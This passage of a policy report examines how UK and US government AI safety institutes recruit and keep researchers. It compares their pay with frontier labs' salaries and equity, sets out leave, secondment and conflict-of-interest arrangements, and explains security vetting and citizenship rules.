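| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £68,770 |

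The employer's pension contribution is 28.97% of the base salary, with nothing contributed on the allowance. At Level 7 that comes to about £21,600 a year (0.2897 × £74,605), bringing the whole package to roughly £166,600. A contribution on the full £145,000 would be about £42,000. Levels 6 and 7 have the same base, so a promotion from the top of Level 6 raises a researcher's salary by £10,000 without increasing the employer's pension contribution.

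Between the two adverts, the Level 7 base rose by £5,835, from £68,770 to £74,605, and the allowance fell by the same amount, from £76,230 to £70,395, so the total stayed at £145,000. The same thing happened at all the other levels. New recruits gain only through the pension, by about £1,700 a year at the top and £1,200 at Level 3. The change probably came between spring and summer 2026, because ResumeGeni's *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*, a repost of an institute advert that was online in April, still has the old Level 3 base, while the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest* had the new one by August.

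An increase in civil service base pay therefore doesn't raise the salary that the institute offers new researchers, though existing staff, whom the adverts don't cover, may have better terms. The top advertised salary was £135,000 in 2023 and has risen by about 7% in nearly three years, probably less than prices have.

The institute can pay a few people more than £145,000. The AI Security Institute's *Research Director* (2025) advert gives £105,000 to £145,000 as the usual range for senior technical staff but offers to consider more for that post. There isn't much room above that range, though. In June 2026 the institute's *Director AISI* advert offered £100,000 to £162,500 to the person who would jointly lead about 200 staff. A researcher on £200,000 would earn more than that maximum. A new director on the minimum would earn £45,000 less than a Level 7 engineer, although the director's pension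 contribution would be higher, at £28,970, because the whole salary counts as base.

### What AI companies pay

The best recent figures come from Anthropic, which had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public in November 2026. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, calculates from the company's prospectus that its average employee cost $106,920 a month in the third quarter of 2026. That is about $1.28 million a year, or £950,000 at the May 2026 exchange rate, which is between six and seven times the Level 7 salary.

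This average covers all of Anthropic's staff, including people in sales, law and recruitment, so the average for researchers is probably higher. It also mainly reflects American pay, and technology companies generally pay less in London. An average this high almost certainly includes shares as well as salaries.

Shares need separate treatment because their value can change enormously after a company grants them. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, puts the combined holdings of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion, or about $44 million each. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million*, reports that at least 400 early hires would have $100 million or more. Someone paid $1.28 million a year would need 34 years to accumulate $44 million, so most of this wealth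 must come from the rise in the share price rather than the shares' value when granted.

Anthropic is an extreme case, and nobody could have counted on this result in 2023, but the general direction was similar at OpenAI. Muppidi reports in *OpenAI’s Stock Compensation Reflect Steep Costs of Talent Wars* that OpenAI told investors its share-based pay had risen more than fivefold in a year. The company also signalled further raises for some staff after Meta recruited several of its researchers. The most famous offers are poor guides to normal pay. Kabir mentions a researcher who reportedly joined Meta for a package worth over $1 billion and left after a year.

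The most important pay comparison for the UK institute would be with Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London and used to employ both Irving and Mudigonda, but that comparison is harder to make. In 2023, The Stack found that job adverts from DeepMind and OpenAI described pay as "competitive" and gave no figures.

### The cost of a two-year stay

The institute usually asks researchers to stay for two years. At Level 7 they would earn £290,000 in that time, plus about £43,000 in pension contributions, for a total of about £333,000. An average Anthropic employee would cost the company about $2.57 million (£1.9 million) over the same period. The difference is nearly £1.6 million before tax.

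That is a rough estimate for one unusually rich company. It also combines salary, which a researcher can rely on, with shares, which could end up worth far more or nothing. Suppose a London researcher has an offer of £250,000 in salary and £250,000 in shares each year (these are invented round numbers that leave out pensions). By choosing the institute at Level 7, the researcher gives up £105,000 a year in salary, or £210,000 over two years. If the shares hold their value, the researcher also gives up £500,000 in shares, for a total cost of £710,000. If the shares become five times as valuable before the researcher can sell them, the total cost is £2.7 million. If the company fails, the cost is only the £210,000 in salary.

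Most of the uncertainty is therefore about the value of shares, which the institute could not match by changing its salary bands. A researcher who thinks AI companies are overvalued might see the institute's offer as much less of a drawback than one who expects another company to rise in value as Anthropic has.

Employees who leave a company typically keep the shares they have fully earned and lose the rest, so someone who has been at a lab for several years may easily be able to afford to take a government salary. Anthropic's stock market debut has put many people in this position. However, they would have a financial interest in a company whose models they might have to test.

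Postdoctoral researchers in Britain usually earn less than £65,000, so even the lowest Level 3 salary would be a raise for most of them. If pay were the only factor, the institute would probably find it easier to recruit from universities and nonprofits than from frontier labs.

Researchers may also recover some of the lost income later. Ellie O'Shea, a consultant at the recruitment firm Trident Search, told The Stack that security clearance makes people more valuable to later employers and can help them get a higher salary. Researchers who have the right to return to a lab job give up even less.

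### The ceiling on US federal pay

The US institute has no equivalent of the technical allowance. NIST uses its own broad pay bands instead of the usual federal grades, but the same ceiling applies. A salary, including the supplement for expensive cities, cannot exceed the fourth level of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for senior political appointees. In 2026 this is about $197,000 (£147,000). The UK and US limits are therefore almost identical, although AI companies pay more in the US. American researchers do somewhat better on pensions, because their whole salary counts towards them.

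Federal agencies can also offer a recruitment bonus of up to 25% of salary for each year that a new employee agrees to stay, for up to four years. With the full bonus, someone at the salary ceiling would earn about $246,000 a year, just under a separate annual limit of about $253,000 on total pay. That is still less than a fifth of what the average Anthropic employee costs. It is unclear how often NIST has offered these bonuses to the institute's recruits.

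Borrowing staff can partly avoid the pay ceiling. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a university can keep paying a professor who works for a federal agency. But the Act covers universities, nonprofits, and state and local governments, so a company like OpenAI could not use it to lend a researcher to the institute. The EU AI Office also has limits on what it can pay, because the EU's staff grades determine salaries.

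### Reasons for accepting less

In its October 2023 report, the Taskforce said its hardest challenge was persuading leading researchers to join. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," it wrote, in a passage quoted in Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive*. In the same passage, it also listed prestige and the chance to learn as advantages of the leading AI organisations.

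The fullest account from someone who made the move is an essay Irving published six months after leaving DeepMind for the institute. It doesn't discuss salary. The closest it comes is a remark that the food is acceptable and that there are more important things than free lunch. Irving gives two main reasons for the switch.

The first is that research on AI safety is advancing too slowly compared with AI itself. Irving thinks many safety methods could work in principle but that all of them still have to pass important tests before anyone can rely on them. Until then, it helps if governments know about the risks and can coordinate on reducing them, because market pressure pushes companies to put speed before caution.

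The second is about where one more senior researcher makes the most difference. Irving argues that every part of AI safety has too few people, but that the shortage is worse in technical work close to policy, particularly among senior people. All but one of the people Irving consulted thought the institute was the better choice. This is hard to weigh, since people tend to ask friends and colleagues who share their concerns.

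Irving adds a more personal reason, which a lab could not have addressed by paying more. Safety research inside a lab can make models safer and also help the company develop AI faster. Irving believes the benefits outweigh the harm in many cases, but found that argument "uneasy to live in day to day", and describes the move as a relief.

The chance to decide what to work on seems to have mattered too. While considering the job, Irving asked what there would be to do if others were already covering evaluations. Someone asked what Irving thought, and Irving wrote a long list of topics on the whiteboard. By October 2024, Irving was working mostly on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) for the risk of losing control of AI.

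Jade Leung took what TIME calls a big pay cut when leaving OpenAI. Leung told the magazine that the chance to shape how AI systems are governed was worth it, and that a body representing the public should make those decisions outside the companies that develop the models. Leung's reason is about who should have authority over AI, while Irving's is mostly about where technical work is scarce. Both are reasons to join a government in particular, and a better-funded nonprofit could not easily have offered the same things.

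The New York Times reports that many of the institute's staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, and some describe their work as a government "tour of duty". The phrase suggests that they see the job as temporary service, which makes the lower pay easier to accept.

Ian Hogarth gave up an asset rather than a salary when he sold his Anthropic stake. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, the year he joined the government. By May 2026, when he spoke to The New York Times, its value was approaching $900 billion, or 225 times as much. Each share would have gained less than that, because the company has issued many new shares since. The newspaper did not report the size of his stake. "I've got a mortgage, so it wasn't a trivial decision at all," he said, adding that the choice was expensive but right.

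Collin Burns, the US institute's director for a few days in April 2026, gave up equity to take the job. Other researchers who hold shares in a former AI company employer may face the same choice, and for some of them selling early would cost more than the pay cut. The UK institute's recent research adverts do not mention shareholdings.

The adverts list benefits that might appeal to a researcher who cares about more than money: freedom from product pressure, opportunities to publish, five days a year for learning, plenty of computing power and pre-release access to several companies' models. The pre-release access is an advantage over working at a frontier lab, because an OpenAI employee, for example, can use OpenAI's unreleased models but normally has to wait for other companies' models to be released.

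All of these accounts come from people who joined, and several were also recruitment material. Irving's essay, for example, ends by inviting readers to apply. That is no reason to doubt that the motives are sincere, but the accounts reveal little about why others declined. Those people may have cared just as much about safety and still wanted the money, disliked the idea of moving to London, or doubted that a body without legal powers could change what companies do. There is also little evidence that the institute recruits well despite its pay. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that it has brought top technical talent into government on lower salaries than the private sector offers, but the evidence they link to is a Civil Service Commission article on class approvals, which is mainly about the hiring process. Better evidence would be the number of offers the institute has made to people at frontier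 labs and the number they have accepted, but it does not seem to have published either.

### The 2026 effort to redesign pay

The AI Security Institute evidently does not think a sense of mission is enough. In 2026 it advertised for an *AISI Pay and Reward Lead*, describing pay and retention as top priorities for its director and chief technical officer. The job pays £44,620, less than a third of a Level 7 salary, and involves running projects on the technical allowance and staff retention, collecting data on competitors' pay, and helping develop "non-standard reward approaches".

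Retention will soon become more urgent because the 24-month appointments of the 15 people recruited on senior pay in 2025 start to run out in the spring of 2027. By then they will have tested several generations of unreleased models, and AI companies will probably want to hire them.

The institute could afford to pay more. Giving each of 100 technical staff another £100,000 a year would cost about £10 million before payroll taxes, or 15% of its £66 million annual budget. In October 2026 the government promised the institute an additional £120 million, Hürriyet Daily News reported in *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Getting permission is probably harder. The pay lead has to work with the parent department and the rest of government, and any large increase would raise ordinary researchers' pay far above the director's pay scale and above the pay of most officials who would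 have to approve it.

A raise of that size would still leave a Level 7 researcher on £245,000, about a quarter of the average cost of an Anthropic employee. It might make more difference to existing staff deciding whether to stay, since they have shown they will work for less than a lab would pay them. A cheaper option would be to make the allowance count towards the pension, which would add up to £20,400 a year at Level 7. But this would mean little to someone who plans to leave after two years, because the civil service's standard pension depends on length of service.

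## Leave of absence, fixed terms and what people do afterwards

A researcher can move from a frontier lab to a government institute by resigning, by taking leave with a right to return, or by going on secondment. University researchers can also work at the institute part-time and keep their academic posts. The arrangement determines who pays the researcher, what happens to any shares they own, and whether they still answer to another employer while they test AI models. The senior lab alumni at the UK institute whose terms are known all resigned from their labs.

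### Four ways to move

Resigning separates a researcher from the lab most completely. The institute pays the whole salary, and the researcher's only remaining duties to the lab are about confidentiality. But resigning is expensive for researchers, who typically forfeit any shares that have not yet vested (become fully theirs), according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026). Any shares they keep can still create a conflict of interest.

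The size of the loss depends partly on the company's rules. OpenAI told its staff in December 2025 that they would no longer have to work six months before any shares vested, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Someone who left OpenAI after a few months would now probably keep some shares.

A researcher on leave remains an employee of the lab, but the government pays their salary. Their shares may continue to vest, which would remove most of the financial penalty of taking the government job. Leave also creates the strongest conflict of interest, because a tester on leave would gain if the company's share price rose and would expect to work there again soon.

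A secondee usually stays on the home employer's payroll, and the host may reimburse some or all of the cost. The secondee's shares vest as normal, and the home employer still decides on pay and promotion. In a part-time post, each employer pays for its part of the week. Academics seldom have unvested shares, though some do paid work for companies or depend on them for research funding.

| Route | Who usually pays | Unvested shares | Source of divided loyalty | Known cases |
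|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resignation | The institute | Usually lost | Vested shares, hope of a later job | Geoffrey Irving, Jade Leung |
| Leave with a right to return | The government | May keep vesting | Still employed by the company | Rob Reich, from Stanford; nobody known from a lab |
| Secondment | The home employer | Keep vesting | Home employer controls pay and promotion | Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, from a nonprofit |
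| Part-time post beside a university job | Both employers | Seldom any | The university and its funders | Yarin Gal, from Oxford |

Irving left Google DeepMind in December 2023 and started at the institute in April 2024, after several months of family travel, walks around London and some mathematics. These dates come from a farewell essay, *Reflections on AISI* (2026), but UKTN's *AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher* (February 2024) still described Irving as working at DeepMind. Leung quit OpenAI, according to TIME. The terms on which Pawan Mudigonda left DeepMind are not public.

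The 15 people the institute recruited on senior pay in mid-2025 were all temporary civil servants, so none of them was on secondment. The published list does not show whether a former employer had promised any of them a job to go back to.

In a 2024 advert for a senior research scientist on Gal's team, the UK AI Safety Institute offered a temporary contract, a loan for existing civil servants, or a secondment for staff of certain public bodies. It also suggested secondment, from a current employer or a third party, as a possible option for candidates who did not meet the nationality rules. Successful applicants had to work at least four days a week for at least 12 months, which would have let an academic keep one day a week at a university. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, still mentions secondments in its 2026 adverts and warns that secondees may get different benefits.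 There seems to be no record of a secondment from a frontier lab.

### Company leave and the US Tech Force

No frontier lab seems to have published a policy on leave for public service. Universities are more used to granting such leave. Stanford gave Reich leave to work at the US institute, and by March 2025 *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (Reich, 2025) again described Stanford as Reich's main job.

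The most detailed description of what a company policy might contain comes from the US Justice Department. Its Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, had to decide whether technology workers could keep earning shares while they worked for the government. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) asked while it was setting up the US Tech Force, a programme to bring about 1,000 technologists into federal agencies. Companies would release some staff for up to two years. Axios' *Trump turns to Big Tech for AI government workforce* (2025) lists Meta, Microsoft and xAI among the first partners and gives salaries of $135,000 to $195,000. OpenAI had joined by March 2026.

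The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026) is about a hypothetical "Company A", which OPM based on conversations with several real companies. In one version, Company A offers unpaid "civic leave" to employees with at least two years of service and a strong performance record. Shares awarded earlier continue to vest and health insurance continues for up to 13 months, but the company stops its retirement contributions until the employee returns.

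The legal difficulty was a criminal statute that bars outsiders from paying federal employees for their government work. Both the payer and the employee can go to prison for breaking it. In earlier cases, the office had asked whether the payment was intentionally and directly linked to the government service. It found no such link here, mainly because Company A had awarded the shares before anyone discussed a government job, and they would have vested the same way during other kinds of leave.

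Suppose an engineer receives $360,000 worth of shares in December 2024, which vest in 12 equal quarterly instalments of $30,000. (The schedule is the office's, but the amounts are invented.) By January 2026, four instalments have vested and eight, worth $240,000, have not. Resigning to join the government means losing all eight. If the engineer takes a year's leave instead, four vest during the government work and the other four after the engineer returns. If the company's share price triples, the loss from resigning rises to $720,000.

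The office was much less comfortable with new awards. A discretionary share grant made just before or after a company nominated someone for government service might look like payment for that service, so the office advised companies to make nominations only after any such grants. It also warned against giving people on government leave better benefits than colleagues on leave for other jobs.

In *Pounding the Rock at OPM* (2026), OPM director Scott Kupor makes the government's case for the arrangement, arguing that almost anyone worth recruiting from the private sector has unvested shares and that expecting them to forfeit these would be unworkable. If so, a rule meant to ensure officials' loyalty would mostly keep skilled people out of government.

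Several ethics lawyers told Nextgov/FCW they were sceptical. Richard Painter, a White House ethics lawyer under George W. Bush, said that advising the government on AI while owning AI stock would have been "a no-go" in that administration. Cynthia Brown of the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington asked why the government was replacing technologists it had pushed out with people who might still be beholden to a company. The office's answer depends heavily on recusal, in which employees stay out of any matter that affects their company. OPM asked the office to assume that employees would recuse themselves, and Painter doubts that recusal will be easy.

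Taking leave also does not guarantee a job to return to. Kupor expects companies to welcome people back, but each company can decide whether to do so, FedScoop reported.

### Why the scheme suits an institute badly

There is no sign that the US institute has recruited anyone through the Tech Force. The institute's call for experts, released the month the programme launched, did not offer company leave as a way to take part. The Tech Force was designed to modernise federal technology, and OPM told the Justice Department that members would work on discrete projects and would not make policy.

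A programmer from Microsoft who improves the tax agency's website can usually avoid matters that affect Microsoft. A researcher from OpenAI at the US institute would have to avoid work on OpenAI's models, and perhaps on Anthropic's too, since a bad result for one company can help the other. Because most of the institute's work concerns a handful of companies, these recusals would remove much of the reason for hiring the researcher.

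The Office of Legal Counsel also assumed that Company A was large, publicly traded and diversified, and did not consider the special problems of start-ups. It suggested that a company with an unusually strong relationship with one agency might be wise not to send employees to that agency, although the law would not require this. The frontier labs' testing agreements with the US institute might well count as such a relationship.

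In principle, though, the reasoning could extend to the institute, because the office wrote in a footnote that its conclusions did not depend on the employee joining the Tech Force. Kupor urged readers to look at that footnote.

Federal agencies can also hire outside experts as consultants, but they are not allowed to do work that regular employees already do, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025). The Intergovernmental Personnel Act excludes for-profit companies, and the institute proposes that Congress consider extending it to those that employ AI security experts, with safeguards against undue influence. It also expects companies to resist lending staff in a crisis, when the companies need them most.

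### Tours of duty and fixed terms

Some of the UK institute's staff speak of a "tour of duty", a military term for a fixed period in one post. The term also fairly describes the contracts of staff hired by exception, which usually last no more than 24 months.

The main argument for short tours is that a researcher who would never choose a civil service career may accept two years in government, particularly if AI companies are likely to want them afterwards. Short tours could also keep an institute's knowledge current. The Institute for Law & AI argues that AI changes so quickly that people working at the frontier, outside government, usually have the most up-to-date expertise, and that keeping hundreds of specialists on competitive salaries would be too expensive.

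The argument against fixed terms is that people may become more useful the longer they stay. When Irving arrived, about 80% of the job was safety cases and 20% was broader advice. By the end the split had reversed, and Irving spent about 80% of the time working across most of the institute's research teams. Irving also thinks the institute has met less friction in government over the years because teams that get results are trusted with more freedom. When researchers leave after two years, the institute loses some of that trust, and their successors have to learn how the government works from the beginning.

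### Who has left the UK institute

Nitarshan Rajkumar, the only frontier AI researcher in the department when the Taskforce began, left the civil service in August 2024 after two years that included setting up the institute and the Bletchley Park summit. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* quotes a statement in which Rajkumar promised to keep working on "advancing global progress in AI" but did not name a new employer.

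In May 2026 Irving, by then the institute's chief scientist, announced that he would move back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and remain an adviser. Irving's next job was running a new nonprofit for alignment research, first called Sequent and now Resolution. Three of its seven named founders, Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, came from the institute. The others came from Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. Resolution said at its launch that more researchers from the institute's alignment team would join, and that it hoped to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

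A nonprofit of that size is a serious competitor for the institute's staff. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base grant of $108 million from a large philanthropic funder and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The total is about £120 million at the May 2026 exchange rate, nearly twice the institute's annual budget, and the funder agreed to it in six weeks. Resolution promises pay well above the norm for nonprofits, though not shares comparable to a frontier lab's. Its founders acknowledge that they may worsen the shortage of experienced alignment researchers by trying to hire the same people as everyone else.

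Joining a lab would have given the founders easier access to advanced models, but they decided against it for two reasons. They think most safety research at the labs has narrowed to a few similar approaches, and they want to be able to raise the alarm if alignment turns out to be very hard. "We might need to yell", they wrote, and that is easier to do from outside.

On leaving DeepMind, Irving believed that most of the safety research worth doing belonged inside AI companies, and expected to give up much of that research to advise on policy. Irving's view changed while in government, and in the farewell essay Irving calls the earlier one "a bad take" and blames it partly on "AI lab blinders". This is one person's experience, but it runs against the idea that lab alumni spend their time in government waiting to go back to industry.

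Leung stopped working full-time at the institute after almost three years. Serving as vice-chair while holding a part-time fellowship at Stanford looks more like the arrangements academics have had with the institute than a return to industry.

Adam Beaumont's move back to GCHQ is the clearest case of someone returning to a former employer. None of these leaders is known to have gone to a frontier lab. That is weak evidence about other staff, because the press probably wouldn't cover an engineer who left for Anthropic or OpenAI after two years.

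The institute does not seem to have published retention figures. Only one of its four technical leaders from May 2024, Chris Summerfield, is still in a comparable post, but four senior people are too few to show how long researchers usually stay. It would be more useful to know what proportion of temporary staff remain after their 24 months and what kind of employer the others join.

### What the prospect of a lab job does to a tester

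Supporters of temporary service see people moving back to industry as a benefit. Someone who has worked at an institute knows what officials need to decide, which evidence they trust and how slowly they move, and can explain this to colleagues at a lab. Governments gain similar knowledge when they hire from labs. Within days of joining, Irving was helping with the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, safety promises that AI companies made in May 2024. Knowing how a lab works must have helped, but Irving had been employed by one of the affected companies only a few months earlier, which can look like a conflict of interest.

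Researchers who hope to work for an AI company may avoid upsetting it. They might, without falsifying anything, describe a worrying result in milder language or choose a research topic that the companies like.

For some of the institute's work, this incentive probably encourages staff to expose flaws instead. Labs hire people to attack their own models, so a tester who breaks a safeguard that nobody else could break becomes a stronger job candidate. The institute's staff have found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested, according to The New York Times, which suggests they are not afraid of embarrassing the companies. The risk is greater where the work depends on judgement, such as deciding whether a model's abilities are dangerous enough to advise ministers to act. It is also hard for outsiders to check, because the institute shares much of its research only with certain government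 agencies and companies.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the institute's access to models depends on the companies' goodwill. The institute would therefore have a reason to be tactful even if every researcher promised never to work for a lab. A manager could soften a report to protect that access just as easily as a researcher could to protect a career. Resolution's founders may face similar pressure, since they expect to need models that labs do not release widely.

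A recent graduate who has never worked at OpenAI may also want a job there, perhaps more than someone who resigned from it and lost shares by doing so. Rules that apply only to former lab employees would not cover the graduate. Restrictions on later jobs would cover both, but the Institute for Law & AI warns that American post-service restrictions could interfere with people's work long after a brief government stint, which might discourage the people that short tours are meant to attract.

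Leave with vesting shares is the most concerning arrangement because the financial interest is certain and continues throughout the person's service. A researcher who has resigned may still want to go back, but has no promise of a job and can sell any vested shares, as Ian Hogarth did with his Anthropic stake, unless the company restricts sales. An institute using company leave could reduce the problem by giving people on leave work that doesn't involve judging particular companies' models, such as building general testing software, but this would also keep them away from the evaluations for which their lab experience is most valuable.

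## Citizenship, residency and security clearance

Researchers who move from an AI company to a government institute must pass background checks and may need a particular citizenship. The UK institute considers people of any nationality for technical work, and in 2026 it lowered the level of vetting it asks for in some job adverts. The US institute seeks US citizens and reserves some of its most sensitive posts for people who already hold a high-level security clearance (official approval to see secret information).

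### The four UK levels

The British government classifies most of its information as official and the rest as secret or top secret. It has four main levels of security check, and each department decides which level a job needs.

The lowest level of screening is the baseline check, formally the Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS), which every civil servant must pass. The employer confirms the person's identity, right to work in the UK, recent employment and any unspent criminal convictions (those the person must still declare). According to the government's guide *National security vetting*, the check is not formally a clearance. It gives access to official information and, in exceptional cases and under supervision, to secret material.

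The counter-terrorist check (CTC) adds a security questionnaire, a check of older convictions and a search of the records of MI5, the domestic security service. It is for people who work near public figures at risk of attack, or who have access to places or information terrorists might want. All parliamentary staff need it because they can move freely around the parliamentary estate, according to the Institute for Government's *Government security vetting*. A machine-learning researcher in a central London government office may need it for a similar reason, even if their work is unrelated to terrorism.

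The security check (SC) adds a search of the person's credit and financial history. It allows regular, unsupervised access to secret material and occasional supervised access to top secret material.

Developed vetting (DV), for frequent access to top secret material, is much more intrusive. Investigators review all of the applicant's finances, including any shared with a partner, and interview people who know the applicant. They also interview the applicant, usually for about three hours. The government's guidance for applicants, *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, lists the themes as loyalty, family background, past drug use, money, general political views, foreign travel and hobbies.

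| Level | UK residency the institute usually expects | UK residency the Home Office normally expects | Time to complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline check | None stated | None stated | About 5–10 days |
| Counter-terrorist check | 2 years | 3 years | Target of 25 days |
| Security check | 2 years | 5 years | Target of 25 days |
| Developed vetting | 10 years | 10 years | Target of 95 days |

Residency matters because investigators rely on British records, which contain little about recent arrivals. The Cabinet Office's *HMG Personnel Security Controls* (2018) explains that a short stay in the UK does not automatically rule out a clearance, but the department has to decide whether it can find out enough about the applicant. Even for the baseline check, people who have spent six months or more of the past three years abroad must account for that time, and the employer may ask for police certificates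 from other countries.

Departments set their own rules of thumb, so the numbers in the table differ. The Home Office's *Security Checks* lists five years of UK residence for SC. The Department for Business and Trade (DBT) requires three of the last five years. DSIT, the AI Security Institute's parent department, usually expects five, according to its job advert for a *National Security Vetting Manager*. The institute is therefore generous in expecting only two years of its own staff. Someone who moved to a London lab three years ago could probably get SC at the institute but might struggle to get it elsewhere in DSIT.

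### How long vetting takes

The official vetting service aims to complete 85% of CTC and SC cases within 25 days and 85% of DV cases within 95 days, Personnel Today reported. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023) found that the service fell far short in the year before the Taskforce began, with only 7% of DV cases meeting the target in April 2022 and only 15% of CTC and SC cases doing so in September. The minister responsible told Parliament that the service was meeting all its targets by November 2025 (Jarvis, 2025, *United Kingdom Security Vetting*). Five months later, he repeated this in a second answer but declined to publish detailed performance data (Jarvis, 2026, *Defence*).

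Even if the target is met, up to 15% of cases can exceed the limit. The minister said that the time depends partly on how complicated a person's background is, so people who have lived in several countries, as many AI researchers have, are probably more likely to face delays. The specialist job board SecurityClearedJobs gives longer estimates than the government even for ordinary cases. Its *How long does it take to obtain security clearance in the UK?* lists six weeks for SC and six to eight for CTC, though this may include paperwork done before the official clock starts.

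Nobody can get a clearance in advance, because an employer has to sponsor the application. The government's guidance advises people not to leave their current job until the clearance comes through. This is sensible for employees of frontier labs, who could give up shares by resigning early and then not get the new job. Recruits who fail vetting have weaker rights of appeal than existing civil servants and may never learn why they failed.

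The Civil Service Commission believes AI companies can hire in a week, so vetting delays matter a great deal. Requiring SC before the start date adds at least several weeks, while requiring only the baseline check adds a week or two. The Cabinet Office allows departments to appoint people conditionally while vetting continues, provided they assess the risk first.

### The UK institute's changing adverts

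At least some of the UK institute's research adverts in 2025 asked for more than the baseline check. AISI's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, for a team that briefs senior officials on where AI is heading, required SC, at least two years of UK residency and a willingness to undergo DV if necessary. A copy of another institute advert on the job site Jobijoba has the same wording. The residency condition ruled out researchers who had just moved to the UK.

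By April 2026 the institute had turned the requirement into a preference in at least one advert. A listing on the Effective Altruism website, *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*, gives preference to candidates who are eligible for clearance, "typically 2+ years UK residency". In August the AI Security Institute called for researchers interested in controlling future AI agents. Recruits must pass the baseline check, and the institute has a "strong preference" for people who would be eligible for CTC. It will state any higher requirement in each job advert. It encourages people to apply even if they don't meet the usual nationality rules, because it may be able to offer roles to applicants of any nationality.

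The requirements have loosened, but the change was less clear-cut than the dates suggest. The August call was an expression of interest, not tied to a specific post, so the institute could still add requirements when a job comes up. AISI also advertised for a research scientist on the standard civil service template, asking only for the baseline check but applying the ordinary nationality rules and ruling out visa sponsorship. The salary figures in that advert match the institute's base pay before the summer of 2026. The institute therefore seems to have been recruiting scientists under at least two sets of conditions at around the same time.

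The ordinary nationality rules still apply to the AI Security Institute's non-technical staff. When it advertised for a pay and reward lead in 2026, it asked for CTC and offered no visa sponsorship. The job was open only to certain groups, mainly British and Irish citizens, Commonwealth citizens with the right to work in the UK, and citizens of the EU and a few neighbouring countries who have settled or pre-settled status, which mostly means they lived in Britain before the end of 2020.

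An American with a British work visa could therefore test unreleased models for the institute but not help set its salaries. According to the institute's website, indefinite leave to remain (permanent residence) is enough for non-technical roles, but under the advert it is enough only for people who were eligible for the EU settlement scheme by the end of 2020.

The nationality rules are set by statute, so the institute must be using a legal exemption for technical staff. It is probably the one in the Aliens' Employment Act 1955, which lets ministers approve foreigners with exceptional qualifications.

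### The US rules

Most US federal jobs are closed to foreigners, whether or not they require a security clearance. A 1976 executive order limits the competitive service, which covers most ordinary federal posts, to US citizens and nationals. The Office of Personnel Management can make an exception when an agency cannot find a qualified citizen. Congress has also long barred agencies from paying most non-citizens who work in the continental United States, with exceptions for groups such as permanent residents seeking citizenship and some refugees.

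NIST required US citizenship for a research scientist post at the institute in December 2025. There is no public sign that it has used the exception for cases where no qualified citizen is available to hire for the institute. It does hire technical staff there under an authority for occupations with a severe shortage of candidates, but such a shortage can still leave some qualified citizens.

The United States has three levels of clearance: confidential, secret and top secret. Someone with a top secret clearance may also need approval for sensitive compartmented information (SCI), intelligence that agencies divide up so that people see only the parts they need. The combination is known as TS/SCI. A 1995 executive order reserves clearances for citizens, but an agency can give a foreigner with special expertise limited access for a specific project. The information must be something that the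 United States would share with that person's country, and investigators must be able to examine the past ten years of the person's life.

The institute's clearance requirements vary widely by post. In a 2026 advert for a cyber expert, NIST accepted only people who already held a TS/SCI clearance, because the work required immediate access to classified intelligence. The post that leads its chemical and biological evaluations had the same condition, according to CAISI's *Biologist Lead Large Language Model Chemical Biological Security Evaluations*. NIST set no clearance condition for a research scientist who would study how AI systems perform in businesses and agencies, or for a manager of the institute's partnerships with frontier labs.

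In Britain, by contrast, the Cabinet Office's policy is that applicants should not need to hold a clearance already, except for short-term posts that a department has to fill urgently. The American requirement for an existing clearance largely limits these jobs to people from the military, the intelligence agencies and their contractors, plus any lab employees who have kept a clearance from an earlier career. An AI researcher who has only worked at universities and a frontier lab can't get a clearance by applying independently.

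Recruits to the US institute also face drug testing and must file a confidential financial disclosure form, which would normally reveal shares in a former employer. Those who pass these checks can still be affected by political suspicion of that employer.

### How many researchers the citizenship rule excludes

Nobody seems to have published a count of leading AI researchers in the United States by citizenship. The nearest figures are by country of first degree. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, revisited a sample of 675 researchers who had papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2019. Of those working at American institutions at the time, 31% had taken their first degree in the United States, 27% in China, 11% in India and 11% in Europe.

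So about 69% had come from universities abroad. That is not the share who were foreign nationals, and still less the share who are today. Some will have become citizens since 2019, and some of the 31% were probably foreign students. Suppose that half of the people with foreign degrees are now citizens, and that everyone with an American degree is. The citizenship rule would then exclude about a third of the group. (The half is a guess, and the true figure could easily be higher or lower.)

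People in this group tend to stay at American institutions. Of the 100 researchers in the sample who had studied in China and were working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, and 41 of those 87 worked for companies. The sample covers universities as well as companies, so it doesn't show the share at frontier labs. However, The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) reports on two studies which found that researchers born and educated in China have held major roles at leading American labs for years.

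According to *Research and Development*, part of a 2026 report from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, including a drop of 80% in the last year. If that continues, a larger share of the researchers in America will probably be citizens, because earlier arrivals will have had time to naturalise. But the US institute would be recruiting from a smaller group than it otherwise would, and competing with the labs for the same people.

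### Three researchers

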